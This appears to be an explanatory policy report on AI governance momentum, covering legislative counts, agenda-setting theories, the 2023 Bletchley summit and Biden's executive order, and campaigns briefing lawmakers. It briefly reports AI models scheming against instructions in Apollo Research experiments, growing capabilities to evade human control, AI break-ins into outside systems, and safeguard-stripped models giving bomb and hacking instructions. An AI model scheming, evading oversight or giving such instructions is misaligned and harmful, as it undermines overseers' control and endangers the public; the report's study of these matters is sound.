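# What sustains or reverses momentum for AI governance among policymakers

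## What does momentum in AI governance mean, and how can it be measured?

AI governance is the body of laws, agreements, public institutions and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable harm through misuse or loss of human control. That part mostly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Momentum means a sustained rise in official attention to AI risk that produces commitments, laws or working institutions, not just speeches.

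Governments' interest has risen, fallen and risen again since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on AI's gravest risks, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, an instruction to federal agencies that the next president could cancel. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that the governor then vetoed. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, lists the turns of 2025: President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules in July, California enacted the safety law SB 53 in September, and Trump signed an order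 against state AI laws in December. By mid-2026 Trump's administration was restricting or delaying the release of leading models on national-security grounds. AI models then broke into outside organisations' systems, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and in September senators began negotiating a safety bill. No such law had passed by the midterm elections in November, and in early December the new Congress had yet to sit.

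The strength of official concern about AI does not show whether that concern is justified. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk from AI, cites the British summit and SB 1047 as signs of "unprecedented" official concern but argues that the case for it needs to be much stronger.

### Four levels of action

News coverage often conflates four different things: attention, commitments, binding law and enforcement. Attention is the easiest to produce and includes speeches, hearings, letters and the introduction of bills. In 2026, for instance, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote to the Speaker of the House to request hearings on the break-ins. Commitments are promises without legal force, such as a summit declaration or a voluntary code that companies sign. Binding law requires someone to act, usually with a penalty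 for failing to do so. Enforcement requires an institution with staff, a budget and the power to inspect or punish.

Some instruments fall between levels. An executive order binds federal agencies, but a new president can revoke it. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has expert staff but may have no power to compel developers to act.

A proposal can fail at each step toward becoming enforced policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes reaching the agenda, the short list of problems officials are seriously considering, from adoption, when officials choose one idea over its competitors and formally make it policy. Legislators can also delay or weaken a policy after adopting it but before enforcement starts. Colorado enacted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. A year later, legislators pushed its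 main compliance dates back to mid-2026, and in 2026 they greatly narrowed its scope.

Measures at the two ends of this scale can differ widely, as they do in Congress. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Yet by August 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk, so federal agencies had no such law to enforce. The only enacted statute in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

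### What the counts measure

Most published figures cover attention and law, and the best-documented ones come from the US states. The three main tallies of enacted laws come from Stanford, MultiState (*2025 State of State AI Policy*), and New York University's Center on Technology Policy, whose director reported its tally in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Stanford's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the previous year's edition, *Policy and Governance* (Stanford HAI, 2025). For bills introduced, *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (IAPP, 2026) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of bills on private-sector AI.

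| State activity | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws enacted (Stanford HAI) | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| Laws enacted (MultiState) | – | 99 | 144 |
| Laws enacted (Brennen) | – | – | 159 |
| Bills introduced (MultiState) | – | 634 | 1,208 |
| Private-sector bills introduced (IAPP) | 86 | – | 589 |

The trackers' totals for 2025 are within about 10 percent of each other, but their growth rates differ more. Stanford's figures imply that the number of laws enacted grew by about 15 percent from 2024 to 2025, while MultiState's imply 45 percent. MultiState's figures also show that attention grew faster than lawmaking. The number of bills introduced nearly doubled, and the ratio of laws enacted to bills introduced fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent. The pace slowed slightly in the first half of 2026. Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws from 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 from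 39 states by the same date in 2025.

Stanford credits the United States with 25 national AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, the most in the G20, followed by South Korea with 17. The newest figures for mentions of AI in legislative proceedings are from 2024. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports 1,889 mentions that year across 75 countries, up from 1,557 in 2023. The 2026 edition has no equivalent count in its contents.

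All of these numbers describe AI policy in general because of how researchers collect them. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the G20 data, explains that the compilers search legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then check the results. They count each law once, whatever its importance. Stanford's state tally counts any enacted bill whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". A law that imposes safety tests on frontier models therefore counts as much as one on chatbots or insurance claims.

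The second kind is far more common. Of the 109 state laws in Brennen's count, 14 regulated companion chatbots. Only one full frontier-model bill, in Illinois, was close to enactment, and Connecticut had adopted only the frontier package's whistleblower protections. Federal bills are just as mixed. The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* describes AI bills from July 2026 that would support childhood cancer research, provide for tax-fraud detection and put anomaly-detection software at border crossings.

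Some of this activity aims to limit regulation. Stanford counted 58 federal AI "regulations" in 2025, up from one in 2016, but the 2025 total includes Trump's orders to remove barriers to AI development and to challenge state AI laws. Stanford also lists Montana's Right to Compute Act, which restricts the government's power to limit computing, among prominent state AI actions. Hearings are similarly ambiguous, because a witness may argue against regulation. Industry's share of witnesses was 13 percent in the 2017–2018 Congress and 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025.

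Measuring concern about catastrophe requires reading what officials and commentators say. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted newspaper articles from the Swedish debate after ChatGPT's release by whether they stressed short-term risk, long-term risk or no risk, and found that academics led the debate more than politicians did. This method can distinguish warnings about extinction from complaints about biased hiring software, though newspaper articles are only an indirect guide to what officials think.

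*What Washington says about AGI* (2026) tried to score every member of Congress on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work) and how much they worried about existential risk. The author used one AI model to search for members' public statements and another to score them. Few members had said anything in public that took AGI seriously, and for 151 of them the search found no substantial quotations about AI. The author calls the exercise subjective and noisy, and some members may have worries they haven't voiced publicly. The paper also dates from January 2026, before that year's security incidents. Still, it comes closer to measuring momentum than any count of bills.

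Voters' attention also needs its own measure, because a poll may find large majorities in favour of AI rules while salience, the weight voters give the issue when they vote, stays low.

### Three accounts of how policy changes

Counts can show that attention rose, but not what it will lead to. Political scientists have three well-known accounts of what follows a rise in attention, all of which predate modern AI.

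John Kingdon based his theory of policymaking on a study of American health and transport policy, published in 1984. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, describe three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials' attention shifts abruptly from one problem to another, sometimes because of a sudden, widely noticed "focusing event". In the policy stream, specialists draft solutions and rework them over years until other specialists accept them. In the politics stream, leaders gain or lose the motive and opportunity to act through elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A law becomes possible when a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. These brief opportunities are called policy windows.

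Attention shifts faster than laws can be drafted, so people who want a law have to prepare it before a crisis. Kingdon called them policy entrepreneurs and compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave" because they can take advantage of a policy window but cannot create one.

Kingdon's account predicts that a frightening AI incident will produce a law only where an acceptable text already exists and the leadership wants to pass it. In September 2026, according to Semafor, companies and advocacy groups were still commenting on an unpublished Senate draft while other members prepared rival and stricter proposals. On Kingdon's account, that is late to be settling the text. However, the account can easily be made to fit any story after the fact. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge the complaint that researchers apply it without consistent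 definitions, and they set out hypotheses to make it testable. A fair test for AI would require defining in advance what counts as a ready proposal and a willing leadership.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones ask why most policy barely moves for decades and then changes abruptly. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* compares the quiet periods to a thermostat, because a push in one direction provokes a push back, as when a group that stands to lose from a rule organises against it. During these periods, a small circle of specialists and agencies holds a "policy monopoly" over the subject. A favourable public image of the policy and rules on who may take part protect that monopoly.

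Policy changes when the process becomes self-reinforcing. Politicians copy one another, so each adoption makes the next more likely. Attention also shifts between aspects of an issue. When Congress debated permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, advocates tied the question to labour standards, human rights, nuclear proliferation and other issues. A legislator could change sides without changing any belief, by giving more weight to an aspect they had ignored. Change can also come through new venues. Most of the action on tobacco grew out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied.

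For AI, this account predicts long stretches of stalemate, then rapid change once officials come to see AI mainly as a security hazard, or once states and courts act where Congress will not. States have begun to act, but mostly on companion chatbots. California and New York passed laws on these in 2025, and most of the 14 that followed in 2026 built on those two. Frontier-model laws spread much more slowly. The theory also allows for change in either direction. A sudden shift of attention towards economic growth or rivalry with China can remove rules as fast as a shift towards danger can create them. A new rule can also provoke the companies it burdens into funding super PACs, US committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

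Kingdon expects people to need years to get used to a new idea before it becomes policy. Baumgartner and Jones think policy can change more suddenly, because an institution with no stake in the old policy needs less persuading. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether a state legislature or a court could adopt strict AI rules that specialists in Washington still consider extreme.

Anthony Downs was the most pessimistic of the three about attention itself. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage cycle:

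1. A problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public hardly notices.
2. A dramatic event brings alarm, together with confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Discouraged, threatened or bored, they lose interest, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem settles into a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

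Downs thought problems were likely to go through this cycle if they harmed only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and lacked lasting drama. AI fits the second condition well, since its users and builders benefit from it now. The other two are harder to judge. A catastrophe could harm everyone, but almost nobody has suffered one yet, and new models and incidents keep creating drama. If AI follows this cycle, alarm about it will fade once voters and legislators see how much growth, convenience or military advantage they would give up by restraining it, unless new events renew the alarm.

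Downs added that the agencies and programmes created at the peak almost always outlive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this on 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Activity peaked and then fell in most policy areas, but in the five areas that allowed a comparison, it averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Their periods exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the first "decade" covered only 1933 to 1939 and the last ran to mid-1982. Governments can also reorganise an agency without changing what it does.

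Their main objection to Downs is that he left unclear whether people discover the costs before or after a government acts. If they discover them before, the alarm may pass without producing a new law or agency. If they discover them afterwards, opponents face an existing agency whose employees and beneficiaries have reasons to defend it. Political scientists call this policy feedback, in which a law in force creates supporters or opponents who affect whether it lasts.

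## What first put catastrophic AI risk on governments' agendas?

Before ChatGPT, few people outside a small circle of researchers took seriously the idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, credits the chatbot's popularity with reviving the idea. ChatGPT let anyone with a browser, including ministers and presidents, try the technology, though it added nothing to the argument. Then, in the spring of 2023, some of the field's best-known scientists warned that later systems could be far more dangerous.

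### The warnings of spring 2023

The first warning to reach a wide audience was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". It also asked for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, audits and legal liability. More than 31,000 people signed. Perrigo recalls that many in the industry dismissed the pause as unenforceable.

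Geoffrey Hinton, often called the godfather of AI, left Google in early May and described some of the dangers of chatbots as "quite scary", the British radio station LBC reported in *Rishi Sunak*. Governments could hardly dismiss the warning, because Hinton was an insider who understood the technology.

Later that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that within fifteen months Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision. But at the time, senators heard the head of a leading company ask for rules when they might have expected him to resist them.

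Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Unlike the March letter, the statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it.

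### Britain's turn

In March 2023 the British government was mainly interested in attracting AI companies. A white paper that month recommended light-touch regulation for this purpose (Hayward, 2023, *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, New Statesman). In April ministers announced a £100 million taskforce, and their press release was mostly about "sovereign" national capability and better public services. By 12 June Prime Minister Sunak was presenting the same £100 million as money for "cutting-edge safety research" (Hayward, 2023).

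Matt Clifford is the best-documented of Sunak's advisers in those months. He was a technology investor who also chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reports that Clifford warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", and that nobody yet knew how to control the models. Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair. Byline Times (2023) asked whether the taskforce might channel public money towards private benefit. The government answered that Hogarth had a duty to identify and deal with any conflicts of interest.

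On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks, and that he asked why the three had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published that declaration six days after the meeting, so either Sunak knew of it in advance or the sources confused two conversations. The UK government's joint statement with the companies, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), supports the wider claim that he raised extreme risks. It says the discussion covered risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

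Sunak also won a promise that British officials could test the companies' models before release, a promise no other government had. He announced it in June as "early or priority access", before anyone had settled what the phrase meant. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and officials later conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. Under the compromise, officials tested the models on the companies' servers, the companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers kept classified information out of their questions. TIME calls the episode an early lesson that the real power lay with the companies.

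Also in June, Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. Clifford, his representative in preparing it, explained the timing to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and companies were expected to release models in 2024 that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Greater investment had so far produced more capable models, but even the developers could not predict which capabilities would appear.

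City AM's *No10* reports that experts in the Government Office for Science judged an existential threat from future AI "highly unlikely", though a discussion paper for the summit found too little evidence to rule one out. Sunak therefore prepared for the threat through research and diplomacy rather than law. Heale reports in *The Spectator* that, in a speech the week before the summit, Sunak announced an AI safety institute but rejected a "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet understood.

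Delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to each country's circumstances. They set no enforceable limits, and Perrigo reports that they did not try to set any.

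Clifford told the MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. They came away with more:

- Bengio agreed to chair a report on the state of the science, loosely inspired by the UN's climate panel.
- Other countries agreed to hold two further summits.
- Nine developers agreed to let a group of allied governments test their next models before release. China was not part of this group.
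- The taskforce became the permanent AI Safety Institute, with about ten times the budget of the American institute founded at the same time.

Clifford defended the testing agreement by arguing that companies lack the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological and cyber threats. He also argued that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and that commercial pressure would make such a delay harder to repeat. But Sunak did not explain how the agreement went beyond the promise he had announced in June, and no law required the companies to keep to the agreement.

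### How Biden's order came about

The White House had an AI policy before ChatGPT but did not treat it as urgent. In October 2022 it published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which gave guidelines on matters such as privacy and surveillance but specified no enforcement (Fortune, 2023). For *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report, Diamond spoke to people who had advised the White House and had worried that it was neglecting AI. Diamond writes that ChatGPT made AI "a central priority".

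President Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, demonstrated ChatGPT to him in the Oval Office. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) dates this to March 2023, and Diamond dates it to early April. An aide asked it to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song, and Biden was impressed. By Diamond's account, the West Wing had already regarded AI as a top priority for weeks. When reporters asked in early April whether AI was dangerous, Biden replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be." In May he told company heads that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

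Jeff Zients, who had become chief of staff in February, pushed the work along, and senior officials met two or three times a week. His deputy Bruce Reed led the effort that produced voluntary safety commitments from the companies and then the order, according to *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, an announcement by Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that later hired him. Good Morning America reported that Barack Obama consulted companies, campaigners and academics on the administration's behalf.

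*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien 2023), an Associated Press article, gives the fullest account of Biden's own motives. He thought the government had acted too late on social media. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it gave Biden "plenty more to worry about". Most of these worries concerned fraud and deception, not mass death. Labour and civil rights groups allied with his party also pressed the White House to address harms that were already happening.

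Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, to place two main duties on leading developers:

- They had to notify the government when they were training potentially dangerous models.
- They had to share the results of safety tests before releasing them.

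Developers thus had to give the government information, but they did not need its permission to train or release a model. Much of the rest of the order told federal agencies what to do within 90 to 365 days, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write testing standards, and the Commerce Department was to issue guidance on watermarks. Other parts covered privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers. Biden could issue the order while Congress was still debating, but the order did not outlast his presidency.

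### Which link was decisive?

The order of events suggests different answers for the two countries. In Washington, AI had become a priority by about March 2023. Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all came later, so they cannot have put AI on Biden's agenda, although they may have strengthened the case for the testing rules. The pause letter came out so close to the demonstration that it cannot be ruled out as an influence. The most likely cause is ChatGPT. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House official, told Diamond that it served to "democratize the fear" that specialists already felt. Biden's and Zients's interest then helps explain how fast the work went.

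Expert authority seems to have been decisive in turning the British government's attention to catastrophic risk. ChatGPT alone does not explain the change, because it had been available for about four months when ministers published their light-touch white paper, and for longer when they announced a taskforce meant mainly for growth. Their emphasis changed in May and June, during the run of expert warnings, which Sunak gave as his reason. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us", he said in June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) likewise describes policymakers as in "a state of panic" after the extinction statement when Sunak announced the summit.

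Every other head of government could read the same sentence, so it does not explain why the summit happened. The summit needed a leader who wanted to host it, and Sunak also hoped to make Britain a centre for AI safety. Gill, of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, gave him credit for attempting global leadership, even as critics complained of a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus".

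These conclusions are tentative because much of the evidence comes from aides and officials, who have reason to stress their leader's foresight, and because two cases are too few to separate the effects of causes that arrived within a few months of one another. The experts might also have had a much smaller audience if ChatGPT had not come first.

Still, both governments were alarmed by a demonstration and a forecast rather than a disaster, so 2023 fits poorly with theories in which a crisis opens the policy window. Kingdon's point about ready proposals fits better. The White House had its blueprint and a new risk-management framework to build on, and Downing Street had a funded taskforce it could redirect, although neither had a worked-out bill on frontier models.

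### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics thought governments were now worrying about the wrong thing. A *Nature* editorial, which the essay *Big bang, low bar* disputes, called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. The AI Now Institute argues that fears about extinction often eclipsed the material harms of corporate AI and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. Its director, Amba Kak, told Perrigo at Bletchley that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", and that this would lead to rules that entrench the largest companies.

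Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk draws the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Three groups each read five news items, consisting of a headline and a short opening text, on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

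The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
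| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about anything else. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Only the 0.42-point drop in the second study supports the critics, but it narrowly missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

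This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which frightening people about extinction makes them dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, since each participant read five items once. A participant can also rate both dangers nine out of ten without giving anything up, whereas a legislature that spends its session on one bill has less time for another. Officials answer to lobbyists and party leaders as well as to their own worries, so no survey of the public can show how they divide up hearings, staff and budgets.

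The results make it less likely that public fear of extinction drove governments in 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, similarly argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people worry more about harms closer to home, such as lost jobs.

Officials' actions in 2023 provide more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Biden's order covered civil rights and consumer protection as well as dangerous models. Delegates at Bletchley discussed bias and misinformation as well as bioweapons, and Kak welcomed what seemed to be a late widening of the agenda. But Britain's new institute concentrated its tests on extreme risks, and Sunak offered no new legislation on present harms. Showing that extreme risks crowded out present harms would require evidence that Sunak would otherwise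 have acted on those harms, and his government had favoured light regulation before the warnings began.

The claim that talk of extinction served the AI companies also has some support. They were included in the summit, and Britain's testing regime depended on their voluntary cooperation. But they did not get the regulation that Kak feared would entrench them. Neither Britain nor the United States required developers to obtain a licence, and the reporting duties in Biden's order fell on the leading companies themselves.

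## How does concern about catastrophic risk spread inside a government?

In 2023 a few leaders and advisers brought concern about catastrophic risk into government. Sunak and Biden have since left office, and most of the legislators who would have to vote for a law took no part in their decisions. For the concern to outlast the people who first felt it, someone has to pass it on to backbenchers, committee members, civil servants and the staff who advise them.

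### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

The best-documented attempt to spread concern about catastrophic risk inside a government is a campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In late 2024 its staff began writing to members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures, where they had no contacts, to offer 45-minute briefings. They asked the politicians they met to sign a public statement about the risk.

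Most of these politicians knew little about AI beforehand. García Martínez (2025), the adviser who led the briefings, estimates in the post *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with it. They had mostly used ChatGPT for small tasks, such as help with a speech. One staffer thought it was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian who had just heard about the dangers assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks. Staff could rarely make up for this lack of knowledge, because an MP typically employs three to five people, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers employ nobody.

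ControlAI's briefers appealed first to authority. They expected that if they just said AI might cause human extinction, the politician would ask how, and they lacked the standing to answer convincingly. So they handed over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and let the politician read the names. Politicians sometimes remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. The briefers explained why the people building AI were worried only after this. The warnings that had moved Sunak in 2023 were therefore still the campaign's main evidence two years later.

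Other material helped too. Briefers pointed out that engineers must show that a bridge, a medicine or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it. They cited a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 percent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. They also described experiments by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which AI models schemed against their instructions. When politicians suggested that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment, the briefers replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares so that they could speak freely too.

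The first staffers and MPs to see the statement predicted that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but some did. The table combines García Martínez's figures with a December 2025 count from TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) and a later count from lgonza's assessment of the campaign, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

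| Date | Briefings | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 70+ | about 24 (one in three of those met) |
| December 2025 | – | 100+ |
| February 2026 | 140 | 100+ |
| May 2026 | 160+ | 125 |

Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Excluding politicians who signed by email or before any meeting, lgonza puts the success rate of the briefings at about 48.5 percent. Dividing all 125 supporters by the 160 briefings would give a misleading rate of nearly four in five, because it would count those politicians.

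Signatories endorse a statement that reports that prize-winning scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction a priority, says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A cautious politician could sign because other people had voiced concern about extinction and the government had already promised a law, although García Martínez takes a signature as acknowledgement of that concern. The statement does not ask for a prohibition, although ControlAI now does.

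lgonza compared ControlAI's 125 supporters with the results of eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which had sympathetic newspapers and a popular cause, signed up 87 MPs in about a year for a referendum on the European Union. ControlAI gained supporters faster than either, with about three full-time advisers and an unfamiliar issue. But the campaigns asked for very different commitments, and lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. The study also had no comparison group of similar politicians who weren't briefed. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk may be readier to worry than those who ignore the invitation.

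ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. According to lgonza, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of the US Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in a similar period. In *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, Andrea credits this work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Hearings are a form of attention that outsiders can check, while the US figures only count the people who listened.

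### Staff and placed experts

A member of staff can shape what a politician reads every week, while a briefing lasts less than an hour. Few staff in Washington specialise in AI. In October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked solely on it (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Moran, a Texas Republican active on AI safety, was about to hire the first. He said that in other offices, the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects.

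Philanthropists have paid to fill this gap. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in about 2022, trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reports that most of its early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. A non-profit can legally pay these fellows' salaries, so an office gains an expert at no cost. GovAI, a research organisation, runs a summer fellowship in Washington, but its fellows do supervised research instead of joining a politician's staff.

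Horizon's funding has caused a long dispute. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding Horizon fellows in the offices of senators leading work on AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI and had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and gives high priority to catastrophic AI risk. Critics told Politico that the fellows could steer Congress away from present harms and towards rules, such as licences for advanced models, that would suit the largest companies.

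The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start, and that Good Ventures, another of the couple's foundations, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had a stake.

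Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves each fellow's work to the host office. It had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows doubted effective altruist ideas and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon also says it accepts no corporate money, according to the grants website fundsforNGOs. That weakens Stretton's description of the fellows as the AI industry's own staffers, but does not settle whether a philanthropist with strong views should pay the people who advise legislators.

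It is harder to tell how much the fellows changed policy. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips, but his office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. Chip controls also appeal to people who worry only about China. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service, so the program does seem to give government lasting expertise, whatever views its fellows hold.

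More direct evidence comes from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Its head, Jason Matheny, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action that he expected from the White House the following week. Biden signed his AI order on 30 October. Matheny had reason to stress RAND's influence, but he made the claim in an internal meeting and before the order came out. His account suggests that experts have the most effect when officials have already decided to act and need help working out the details.

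### Government testers

Official testers have an advantage over campaigners and fellows because the government pays them to find out what AI models can do. Their findings can also reach politicians through routine channels. The House of Lords Library, which prepares background briefings for peers, cited the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The Library, which was not campaigning on the issue, also told peers that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control.

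When a minister cites such findings in a speech, campaigners can use it to persuade the minister's colleagues. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the international scientific report that Bengio had agreed at the Bletchley summit to lead, and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". García Martínez then quoted Kyle's speech to other parliamentarians as evidence that the government recognised the danger.

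Officials can also show the danger directly. Aesop Academy (2026) describes a closed briefing that a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre and the House Homeland Security Committee hosted for all House members on 22 April 2026. Researchers demonstrated frontier models whose safeguards they had removed, and the models readily gave instructions for making bombs and breaking into computers. Attendees said one example concerned an attack on the Capitol.

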